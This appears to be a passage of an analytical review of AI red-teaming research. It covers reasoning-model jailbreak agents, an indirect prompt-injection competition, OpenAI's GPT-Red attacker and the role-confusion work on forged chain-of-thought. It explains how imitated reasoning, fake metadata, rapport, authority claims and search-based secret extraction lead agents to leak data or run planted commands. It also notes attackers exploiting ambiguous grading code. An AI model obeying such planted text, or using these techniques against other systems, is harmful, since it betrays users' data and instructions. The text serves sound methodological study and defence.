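Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, tested how thinking affects an attacking model that writes a single message per attempt. Telling the model to think before writing an attack did not improve its success rate, but adding a thought process to the example attacks it was trained on helped considerably.

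This seems to conflict with SIRAJ, where switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped. But Qwen3-8B's developer had already trained it to reason at length, while Guo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. PAIR's attacker was also an ordinary chat model, and instructing it to assess its attempts made little difference. These results suggest that written reasoning helps mainly when a model has learned to use it, though none of the three studies was designed to test this.

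To create the training examples, Guo and colleagues showed a model about 2,000 jailbreaks from an existing collection. They asked it for a thought process that would lead to such an attack, along with its own version of the attack. The resulting thoughts were useful for training, even though they were reconstructions and did not record how anyone had come up with the original jailbreaks.

The resulting attacker cannot revise an attack after reading the target's reply. Its reasoning may contain a plan or a guess about the target, but no observations of how the target responded to that attack.

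### Useful reasons that may be false

An attacker can do better with its reasoning than without it even when its diagnosis is false, because the diagnosis can lead it to try something new. In the pub quiz, the attacker might wrongly believe that the chatbot trusts organisers and so send a message that also mentions Friday, and the mention of Friday could be what makes the chatbot reveal the word.

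SIRAJ's traces do not rule out this possibility. In one of them, a booking assistant has declined to book an appointment that would cost its user a non-refundable credit. The attacker gives several reasons for the refusal: the user had ruled out such bookings, the fee policy was clear, and the assistant could ask before acting. It then plans to change both the user's instruction and the policy's wording at once. If the new version succeeded, the attacker could not tell which reason had been right.

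In another published run, the attacker's first revision failed, and its second got an email assistant to send out its user's password. Between the two revisions, the attacker changed the user's pretext and shortened a deadline in the planted email. The tool that opens links also returned a blank in the failed round and a success message in the next, but it does not appear in the attacker's list of techniques. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain why the second revision worked.

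SIRAJ's results against other models suggest that it learned to attack models in general more than it learned the weaknesses of one target. Zhou and colleagues trained it only on attacks against GPT-5-mini, and its success rate against that model was 23.8 points higher than the untrained attacker's. The gain was 27.5 points against o4-mini, which it never attacked in training. The two targets may share weaknesses, but the attacker may also have become more persuasive.

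Researchers can separate an explanation's usefulness from its truth by giving an attacker a wrong explanation and measuring how much worse it does. Sabbaghi and colleagues came close to doing this with their own attacker. In each round, the attacker writes 16 attacks and ranks them by how likely the target is to begin a compliant answer to each. A feedback model receives a ranked sample and explains why the better attacks beat the worse ones. Another model uses this explanation to rewrite the attacker's instructions for the next round.

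When the researchers reversed the ranking, the feedback model wrote an explanation that contradicted its original one, so it could evidently produce a plausible account of either ranking. They then reran ten requests on which the attacker had succeeded after at least one round of feedback, this time using the wrong ranking throughout. The attacker succeeded on five with the ranking reversed and on four with it shuffled.

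The explanations therefore seem to have influenced the search, and those based on the true ranking worked better, though the attacker still succeeded about half the time with feedback based on a false ranking. The size of the drop is uncertain because the attacker's output is partly random. The researchers chose the ten requests because the attacker had already succeeded on them, and some might have failed on a second run even with the correct order.

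This limits what a tester can conclude from a successful attack. Taken at face value, the figures for the correct and reversed orders suggest that a true explanation always leads to success and a false one does so half the time. If so, a tester who gave an explanation a one-half chance of being true before the attack should raise that to only two thirds after it succeeds.

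## Sorting attacks into tactics from their transcripts

One successful attack is weak evidence for the attacker's explanation of it, but testers often have thousands of attacks to study. They can read the transcripts, name the tactics they find and count how often each one occurs. The counts show what attackers do, and may also show why attacks succeed, depending on how the testers chose the attacks and what they compare those attacks with.

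### A study of 2,520 conversations

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports an experiment in which four reasoning models attacked nine target models. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the targets included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. In each conversation, the attacker's instructions contained one of 70 harmful requests, suggested tactics and advice on handling refusals. The attacker then had ten turns to get the target to fulfil the request. Every combination of attacker, target and request gives 2,520 conversations, with 25,200 replies from the targets.

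Three judge models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 of the replies, and their average scores were close to the judges'.

The study's main success rate is 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once. But the study tried each request in 36 conversations, one for each pairing of attacker and target. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the expected rate would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. Only 2.31% to 7.89% of individual replies got a top score, depending on the category of request. At least one attacker got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2.86%, or two requests.

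To test whether the conversations caused the harmful answers, Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the maximum harm score to only three requests. But this control gave each target one chance to answer each request, compared with 40 in the main experiment (four conversations of ten turns).

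A second, better-matched control kept the conversations and the instructions but used an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, as the attacker on ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies received the top score, so ten turns and a list of tactics were not enough by themselves. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability is essential, but their results complicate this. The chat model's average harm score on those ten requests was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 that Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged on the full set.

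### From transcripts to ten tactics

Two research assistants read a random sample of the conversations and added a label for each new tactic they found. They stopped when further conversations yielded no new tactics, then merged the labels into nine categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for tactics they had missed, added a tenth category, and then labelled the attackers' messages using all ten. The sample contained 720 conversations according to the journal article, but 160 according to the preprint of the same title, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025).

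Readers who label transcripts without a fixed list of tactics can notice ones that nobody expected. But they can count only tactics that fit within the unit they label. Gemini labelled each message in isolation, so it could not detect tactics that develop over several turns. Its labels therefore could not measure gradual escalation, one of five techniques to which Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the attackers' success.

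A label can also distract readers from why an attack worked. In the pub quiz, a labeller would probably tag the successful message as impersonation, because the attacker posed as the organiser. If the mention of Friday released the word, readers would wrongly attribute the success to impersonation, because the mention of Friday had no label.

Flattery and other rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research framing in 68.56%, a hypothetical situation in 65.67%, and dense technical jargon in 44.42%. These shares add up to more than 260%, so the average message combined more than two tactics. If such a message succeeds, the labels alone do not show which tactic helped.

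The shares also depend heavily on what the researchers told the attackers to do. The preprint lists eight suggested tactics: educational framing, role-playing, hypothetical scenarios, flattery or rapport, disaster preparedness, social engineering, focusing on the forbidden topic within a simulation, and having the target play an antagonist. All three of the most common tactics in the transcripts are on this list. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that the tactics largely matched the instructions and that the attackers showed little creativity. The 84.75% figure therefore reflects how the attackers followed their instructions more than what works on the targets.

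Technical jargon is more interesting because the instructions did not suggest it. Messages that used it averaged 532 tokens, and the longest was 8,001. Other researchers have reported that excessive complexity can get past safety filters, so the attackers may have found a real weakness by accident. The count does not establish this, since reasoning models may normally write long, technical messages about technical subjects.

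The attacker did not appear able to jailbreak the target when the researchers gave it only a brief order to do so, so the full instructions evidently helped. But the brief version left out everything else, including the suggested tactics, the plan for escalating over ten turns and the advice on refusals. The researchers would have had to remove only flattery from the full instructions to learn whether it mattered.

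Some evidence in the study suggests that the choice of tactics does not explain most of the difference in the attackers' success. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the pattern of tactics as consistent across the attackers, but DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3 on only 12.86%.

### What the conversations showed about the attackers

The researchers found a likely reason for Qwen3's failures by reading its messages. It often told the target which questions it would ask, or explained its persuasive strategy, despite instructions to keep the strategy hidden. At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak, which steered the conversation towards safe topics. Its targets refused 2,003 times in 6,300 replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's targets refused 801 times.

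DeepSeek-R1's harm scores fell in the later turns because it had stopped asking for harmful content. This is clear from the transcripts, but someone looking only at the scores could think the targets had become more careful. Once DeepSeek-R1 recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded, it often refused to continue, citing ethical or safety limits, or summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for further detail, and its scores stayed high or rose.

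These findings are more reliable than the tactic counts because they mostly concern behavior visible in the text. If an attacker argues for safety or stops asking, that is enough to explain its falling score. The claim that Qwen3 caused refusals by disclosing its plans is less certain, because the targets might have refused its requests anyway. A tester could check this by deleting the disclosed plans from Qwen3's messages and sending the rest to the same targets.

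The thank-you messages could also distort the counts, because a labeller could reasonably classify them as rapport-building even though the attack had already succeeded. Counting only the messages sent before the first top score would avoid this.

Hagendorff and colleagues found a defence without needing the ten tactics. They added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had sought or escalated towards something harmful. With this instruction in place, 5 of the 900 replies that DeepSeek-R1 obtained got the top harm score, and the average score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 in the main experiment. The researchers tested the defence on only ten of the requests and did not measure whether it made the targets less helpful on ordinary tasks.

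### Twenty-seven strategies ranked by success

A ranking by success rate comes closer to measuring effect than a count does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a ranking, based on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants planted prompt injections in emails, code files and similar material. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing this. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

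The researchers first had Gemini 3 Flash describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and Gemini 3 Flash named each cluster from ten examples. Gemini 3 Pro cut these down to a short list, which people then inspected and revised, leaving 27 strategies. The researchers labeled every attempt with the strategies it used, four on average, and calculated how often attempts using each strategy succeeded. The table shows the three strategies with the highest success rates, the three with the lowest and the three most used.

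| Strategy | Attempts using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the agent's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent not to think critically | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Promising rewards or threatening punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Telling the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 3.0% |
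| Giving words a new meaning | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals and rapport-building | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The most popular strategy, arguing that the action is justified, appeared in about half of all attempts but came only in the middle of the ranking. Rapport-building came last, although it was the most common tactic in the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues studied. Both results can hold because a few lines planted in an email can't build rapport over ten turns, and the two studies had different targets and goals. A tactic's popularity in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of its success in another.

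Most differences in the ranking are small, with all but the bottom three strategies having success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Even if every attempt were independent, the rates of the top two would each have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.17 percentage points, so the 0.2-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

A larger problem is that participants chose where to use each strategy. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that use tools, such as shopping or email assistants, but in only 2.51% of attempts on coding agents. Suppose that a strategy has no effect, and succeeds as often as the average attempt in each setting. If 90% of its uses are against tool-using agents and 10% against coding agents, its overall rate will be

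0.9 × 4.82% + 0.1 × 2.51% ≈ 4.6%

This useless strategy would top the ranking. If the proportions were reversed, its success rate would be about 2.7%, and it would rank below 24 of the 27 strategies. The choice of target model could distort the ranking even more, because success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attackers' skill may also distort the rankings. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a strategy could rank highly because a few good attackers liked it. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants who made many attempts with one strategy may have biased the results, and say they did not know how to correct for this.

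The ranking also varied by type of agent and by group of models. The top three strategies for tool-using agents, coding agents and agents that operate a graphical interface overlapped only in hiding a harmful command among harmless ones. Imitating the agent's reasoning was among the top three for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and models with downloadable weights, but the other two strategies varied.

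The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on the competition's models and two others. This time, three other strategies had the highest success rates, at around 30%: writing out the harmful tool call in full, using fake structural markers, and inventing earlier conversation. Imitating the agent's reasoning did slightly worse, at 27%, perhaps because models format their reasoning differently. Some attacks also failed on the same model they had originally worked on. During the competition, the organisers had judged each attack only once per model, so they could not distinguish reliable attacks from those that had succeeded by chance.

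### How retries give credit to the wrong tactic

Luck matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attacker has ten tactics, and each try has a 10% chance of success whatever the attacker writes. If the attacker uses the tactics in a fixed order and stops when one succeeds, it will succeed on about 65% of requests. Many of the successful transcripts will show several failures followed by a success, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the last tactic worked by exploiting a weakness.

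Counting those final tactics over many requests ranks equally effective tactics by the order in which the attacker tried them. Out of 100 requests, the first tactic will succeed on about 10. The attacker tries the second on the remaining 90, where it succeeds on about 9, and so on down to the tenth, which succeeds on about 4.

Dividing each tactic's successes by its uses corrects this if all requests are equally hard. The tenth tactic succeeds less often because the attacker reaches it less often, and its rate per use is still 10%. Real requests vary in difficulty, however. Suppose now that the target gives way on 20% of tries for half of the requests and never for the other half. The first tactic's success rate is again 10%. By the tenth try, the attacker has already succeeded on most of the easier requests, and only 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of them remain. The tenth tactic's success rate is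 therefore

(0.5 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8⁹ + 0.5) ≈ 2.4%

The two tactics are equally useless, but their success rates are 10% and 2.4% only because the attacker used one of them first. If an attacker saves its most elaborate tactics for requests the target keeps refusing, those tactics will look less effective than they are. The same bias could affect the competition data, because participants could watch an attack fail before choosing another strategy.

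In a conversation, it is also hard to tell which message made an attack succeed, because the target's reply can depend on everything the attacker wrote earlier. A flattering opening might help a later request succeed, or it might have no effect. Hagendorff and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely next token, which makes repeated runs more alike. But their attackers had ten differently worded messages per conversation, and any of these could have succeeded through a chance choice of words.

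### What plain repetition achieves

The calculations above assume that a target will sometimes comply for no particular reason. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how often this happens. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models. None of the requests had succeeded with one try each. With 100 tries, half of them succeeded at least once, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

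That rate is higher than any of the eight attacks in the study achieved against the same model with the same judge. The best of them reached 30%, although it had only one try per request and the others had at most 25. One of the researchers informally read the replies to the repeated requests and put the success rate at about 42%, so most of the successes the judge counted were real. A cruder judge, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text.

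Chouldechova and colleagues scored 83% by repeating unchanged requests, with 50 tries. They compared this with an earlier study that tested 17 jailbreaks on the same chat model. With about the same number of tries, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but many of the named jailbreaks may have been no better than asking again.

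They also found out why a target can look safe on one try and unsafe on many. Making the replies more random changed how evenly the chance of success was spread over the requests, but it barely changed the average success rate on a single try, which stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% however often a tester repeats them. If all 100 have a 20% chance on each try, the single-try rate is the same, but nearly all of them will succeed at least once within 49 tries.

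The number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that uses a fictional scenario and one that rewrites the request. They first gave the fictional scenario one try per request and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack won by 64% to 32%. When they gave the fictional scenario five tries and the rewriting attack a single search of five rounds, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. The size of the reversal is uncertain because they ran each comparison only once, and the rewriting attack had fewer starting points as well as fewer tries in the second.

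The simple retry formula overestimates how much retrying improved the fictional scenario's success rate. If the scenario had a 32% chance of working on every request, five tries would have raised its rate to 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%. It reached 66%, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first of eight attacks, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge checked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when the judge scored the content of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

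### When the choice of strategy matters less than the writing

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker benefits from having many named strategies. It puts five multi-turn attackers in a common framework and divides each into interchangeable parts. One part supplies the general strategy, another writes the messages, and others revise failed messages and determine when to start again.

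The original conditions had favoured some attackers. Against GPT-4o, Chain of Attack had the highest success rate, 92.5%, and Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions to the harmful request, was fourth with 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues then limited all five attackers to ten exchanges with the target and counted only successes that three judges agreed on. Under these limits, Crescendo led with 67.3%, and Chain of Attack fell to 44.7%.

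A further experiment compared Crescendo with XTeaming, an attacker that prepares a pool of different strategies in advance. Both used the same methods for revising messages and deciding when to start again. XTeaming used a new strategy on each run, while Crescendo kept its single strategy and relied on randomness to vary the messages. The two eventually reached similar success rates, and Crescendo did so in fewer runs. Sorting XTeaming's successful attacks by strategy might have suggested that each strategy exploited a different weakness, even though repeated attempts with one strategy would have done about as well.

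Chance was only part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those from the other attackers, its success rate fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo and XTeaming may do well because both base each message on the target's latest reply. The attacker's writing skill therefore matters, but a list of strategy names would not capture it.

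### Comparing tactics fairly

To find out whether a tactic works, a tester has to assign it at random, because an attacker that chooses its own tactics may use some only on requests that look easy, or only after others have failed. Each tactic also needs several wordings, since one clumsy message could make a good tactic look useless. Tactics often appear together, so the tester should try them both separately and in combination.

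Every tactic should also face the same requests and targets, with the same number of turns and tries. The tester needs a baseline that repeats the plain request equally often, as both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The final judge should be independent of any model that guided the attack, and the tester should check the judge's errors separately for each tactic. Otherwise a tactic may score well only because it produces replies that the judge misgrades.

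Such comparisons need many attempts. To distinguish a tactic that succeeds 15% of the time from a baseline of 10%, a tester needs about 680 independent attempts with each. This allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Comparing ten tactics with each other takes even more attempts, because among so many comparisons some differences will look convincing by chance.

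Experiments with matched controls suggest that some persuasion does work. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested principles that influence people, such as authority and commitment, on GPT-4o mini. The model complied with objectionable requests in 72.0% of cases when the message used one of these principles, compared with 33.3% in the controls. Their more rigorous follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), covered 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion still raised compliance, but according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, the effects were markedly weaker than on the older models. A tactic that exposed a weakness in an older model may therefore not expose the same weakness in a newer one.

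## An attack found by GPT-Red and explained by others

Most of the attackers described so far worked from tactics that people had suggested. An attacker that learns from its own successes can also find tactics that nobody suggested, and its developer may have a working attack without a tested explanation of why it works. GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI described in July 2026, found such an attack, and researchers outside OpenAI ran the experiments that best explain it.

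### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an earlier attacker, which it built for the Atlas browser and announced in December 2025. It chose this method because an attack on a browser agent can take tens or hundreds of steps, and only the end shows whether the attack worked. The attacker could read the target's private reasoning, and it found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

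GPT-Red adds self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training round. The training software picks a task, a target and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. It also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or an email body. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target through a query tool and revises it. The tool can return the target's actions, comments from judge models and the probability the target gave to each token it wrote.

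When GPT-Red submits the final version of its attack, the software checks that it follows the rules, inserts it, and lets the target continue its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and nothing if it breaks the rules. This reward doesn't depend on what GPT-Red wrote about why the attack should work. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Training then adjusts both models.

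The query tool also lets GPT-Red improve an attack without knowing why its changes help. Suppose a draft fails, but the probability of the target taking the first step towards the harmful action rises from 1% to 5%. GPT-Red can keep the change that caused the rise and try another.

Attackers trained against only one target tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many targets. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so some of them probably exploited a weakness particular to one model. SIRAJ's training, by contrast, helped it just as much against a model it had never attacked.

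GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Part of this lead comes from the query tool, since GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well as the humans when it lacked the tool and much better when it had it.

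### Planted text that imitates the target's reasoning

The attack GPT-Red discovered is a search result written to look like the target's own chain of thought. In Wallace and colleagues' example, the result begins with realistic content, followed by reasoning about what an invented policy requires and then a command that sends the user's data to the attacker. The target referred to the planted reasoning as if it were its own and ran the command. In the pub quiz, the equivalent would be a message that reads like the chatbot's private notes, in which the chatbot has already concluded that it may reveal the word.

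Early in training, the attackers wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions, and the targets learned to resist them. Imitated reasoning emerged late in training, along with other complex attacks. Wallace and colleagues do not say at what step it emerged, but OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering it.

The target's trace is the main evidence for how the attack worked, and it can be ambiguous. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked for a printable agenda for a children's flag-football camp. A search result contained fake reasoning that the agenda must tell parents to pay their fees into a certain account. GPT-5.1 then reasoned that the payment line was appropriate to include and had to be reproduced exactly, and the finished agenda contained it. The trace shows that GPT-5.1 adopted the requirement, but not where it thought the requirement came from. It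 might have mistaken the line for its own conclusion, for something the user wanted, or for a fact about the camp.

A trace in which the model explicitly describes the planted text as its own earlier reasoning is better evidence. But the hint experiments showed that models can misreport what influenced them, so even this evidence needs testing.

GPT-Red's reasoning might have included the hypothesis that the target would mistake the text for its own thoughts, or GPT-Red may simply have kept a style that earned rewards. Neither Wallace and colleagues' paper nor OpenAI's announcement analyses GPT-Red's reasoning for this or any other attack. The paper classifies attacks by what they look like. It prints a few lines of the attacker's reasoning beside one unrelated example, and these are mostly remarks about what to try next.

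### Why the imitation works

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) discovered the same attack independently and explained it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, published in March, four months before OpenAI described GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the paper as concurrent work.

Before a model reads a conversation, the chat software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as system instructions, user message, tool output, or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to give these roles different levels of authority, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. For example, a model should obey its user but treat a webpage only as information. It should also rely on its own reasoning, because it reasons in order to act on the conclusion. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge who wrote a text mostly by how it sounds, which can override the labels. They call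 this failure role confusion.

They first tested this from the outside by sending 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, with and without a passage of forged reasoning that concluded the request was allowed. The forged reasoning raised the success rate from at most 4% on any model to about 60% on average. It also worked when they hid it in a webpage alongside a command to upload a private file. Agents obeyed in 56% to 70% of cases, while the command alone rarely worked on most of the models.

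Two variations on the harmful requests tested whether the attack depended on the quality of the forged argument or on its style. When the researchers replaced the argument with an absurd one, for instance that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt, the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible arguments. When they kept the argument but reworded it in ordinary prose, the rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack therefore depended heavily on the argument's style and hardly at all on its quality. Someone labelling the transcripts by tactic would probably have recorded that the attacker cited a policy or justified the request, which leaves out the style.

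To see what happened inside the models, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the marks for every role in turn. The text was the same each time, so a probe could learn only the effect of the marks. For each token, the probe estimates the probability that the model treats it as belonging to a given role. The score for reasoning is

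CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal activity at token t, and the name comes from "chain of thought". Userness is the same score for the user's role.

The researchers tried the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's real reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. It still scored 83% when they removed every role mark, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's. In the attacks on the same model, forged reasoning inside the user's message averaged 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning.

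They also removed features of the style one at a time.

| What the researchers changed in the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| The clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The success rate falls roughly in line with the score. The paper attributes these results to gpt-oss-20b, but it also reports a success rate above 80% for that model in the main experiment, so the 61% in the first row is doubtful.

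Ye and colleagues got their most striking result by sorting 626 attempts by CoTness. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Half the attempts used the forged style and half the plain rewording. If the forged versions succeeded more than 80% of the time and the reworded ones about 10%, a score that only distinguished the two styles would give nearly the same result.

A second experiment is more convincing because the command stayed the same. The researchers placed one fixed command to leak a file inside 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The framings that claimed to be the user might simply have been better attacks, so the researchers fitted a model that takes the claim into account. For those framings, it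 comes to

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 0.84 + 6.01 × Userness

For the same claim, raising Userness from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the predicted success rate from about 33% to 62%. So before the model began its answer, the probe had detected something that a reader of the framing would miss.

These experiments show that the style makes the attack succeed and changes how the model represents the text. They don't fully establish that the attack succeeds because of the changed representation. To show that, the researchers would have to change the representation directly while leaving the text alone. They also probed only four models with downloadable weights, the largest with 120 billion parameters. These didn't include GPT-5.1, the model whose traces OpenAI published.

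In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, used an adapted probe to measure how strongly two other models registered planted text as system instructions. The chance that a random successful attack scored higher than a random harmless input was 0.82 on the first model and 0.80 on the second, where guessing would give 0.5. For failed attacks, it was 0.63 and 0.76. The link between role confusion and success appears in both models, though it is weak in the second.

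A different measure, which tracks how far the model's attention moves from its task to the planted text, did better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on the successful attacks. The collection included many kinds of prompt injection, and role confusion may explain only some of them.

Models also use cues other than style. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) distinguish content (the style and sense of a text) from structure (the marks around it). An attacker cannot insert the real marks, but can write text that resembles them. The researchers showed models long conversations and asked whether a given snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake structure did. Fake structure often fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did.

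GPT-Red also seems to have found the structural weakness. In a test on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red invented metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### A search for a PIN and a request for Chinese

Explaining imitated reasoning took many experiments on the target, but the attacker's tool trace is enough to explain some attacks. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the target had to keep a PIN secret. GPT-Red used its query tool to run an *n*-ary search, which divides the remaining possibilities into *n* groups, finds out which group contains the answer, and repeats. The search found the correct PIN, 3207.

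There are 10,000 four-digit PINs. If the target answers only yes or no, each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Thirteen answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 PINs, but fourteen can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so fourteen questions are always enough. If each answer instead identifies one of ten groups, four questions are enough, since 10⁴ = 10,000.

The trace of such a search shows how the PIN leaks. Each answer rules out some of the numbers, and a reader can follow the possibilities down to one. Luck is a poor explanation, because a search whose answers had nothing to do with the PIN would reach the right number about once in 10,000 times. The trace also suggests preventing the target from answering questions about the PIN, as well as from stating it. A reader can draw these conclusions without relying on the attacker's description of what it was doing.

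The argument assumes that the attacker did not already know the PIN. GPT-Red's tasks of this type build on a training set described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker can read the instructions it is trying to break. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red used the search to identify the number, which implies that GPT-Red had not seen the PIN. A tester could check this by changing the PIN without telling the attacker and running the search again.

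The paper quotes GPT-Red's reasoning only from another task, in which the target had to name the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a message with two brands and labelled the first as background data. It then wrote a program that sent the target five versions of this message, five times each. Four versions got the target to name the wrong brand every time, but the fifth, which formatted the labels differently, did so only once.

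If the format made no difference, the chance of all four failures falling on a single version would be 25/12,650, or about 0.2%. GPT-Red had therefore run a small but informative experiment on what made its attack work, but it noted in its reasoning afterwards only that the original version worked and could be submitted. The tool trace is more useful here than the attacker's comments. The exact cause remains unclear, though, because the fifth version differed from the others in more than its format.

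An attacker can also succeed without the target doing anything wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system instructions told the target never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker, posing as an ordinary user, asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code treated a Chinese reply as a violation and recorded a successful attack, though few people would say that answering in Chinese breaks a rule about emojis. The weakness was in the instruction and the grading code. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

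OpenAI had taken precautions against this. Guo and colleagues graded IH-Challenge with code because a model acting as judge is easier to fool. They required the code to stay valid whatever the attacker wrote, tested it on sample replies that should pass or fail, and reviewed the tasks by hand. But they warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. The people or models that write the sample replies can include only the cases they think of, and an attacker in training is rewarded for finding cases they missed. GPT-Red's rule against invalid attacks would not help either, because a request for Chinese is a valid message.

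Any weakness the attacker named in the target would be imaginary, as it was when a moderation filter counted refusals as successes. The error also affects training, because a target that loses its reward whenever it writes Chinese will learn to avoid Chinese. The developer would then have made the model less useful because of a fault in the grading code. A tester can catch this by reading the target's replies, but not from the verdict and the attacker's notes alone.

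### Repair without a stated explanation

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of imitated-reasoning attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. As with the Atlas agent, the training did not require anyone to know why the attacks worked.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 is several versions newer than GPT-5.1 and differs in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without the attacks. Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a smaller model, GPT-5-Mini, on IH-Challenge against an attacker that did not itself learn. The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its resistance to people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It did slightly worse on two measures of ordinary chat quality. Adversarial training can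 evidently produce such gains, but its share of GPT-5.6's improvement is unknown.

OpenAI also checked GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and for losses in general ability, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

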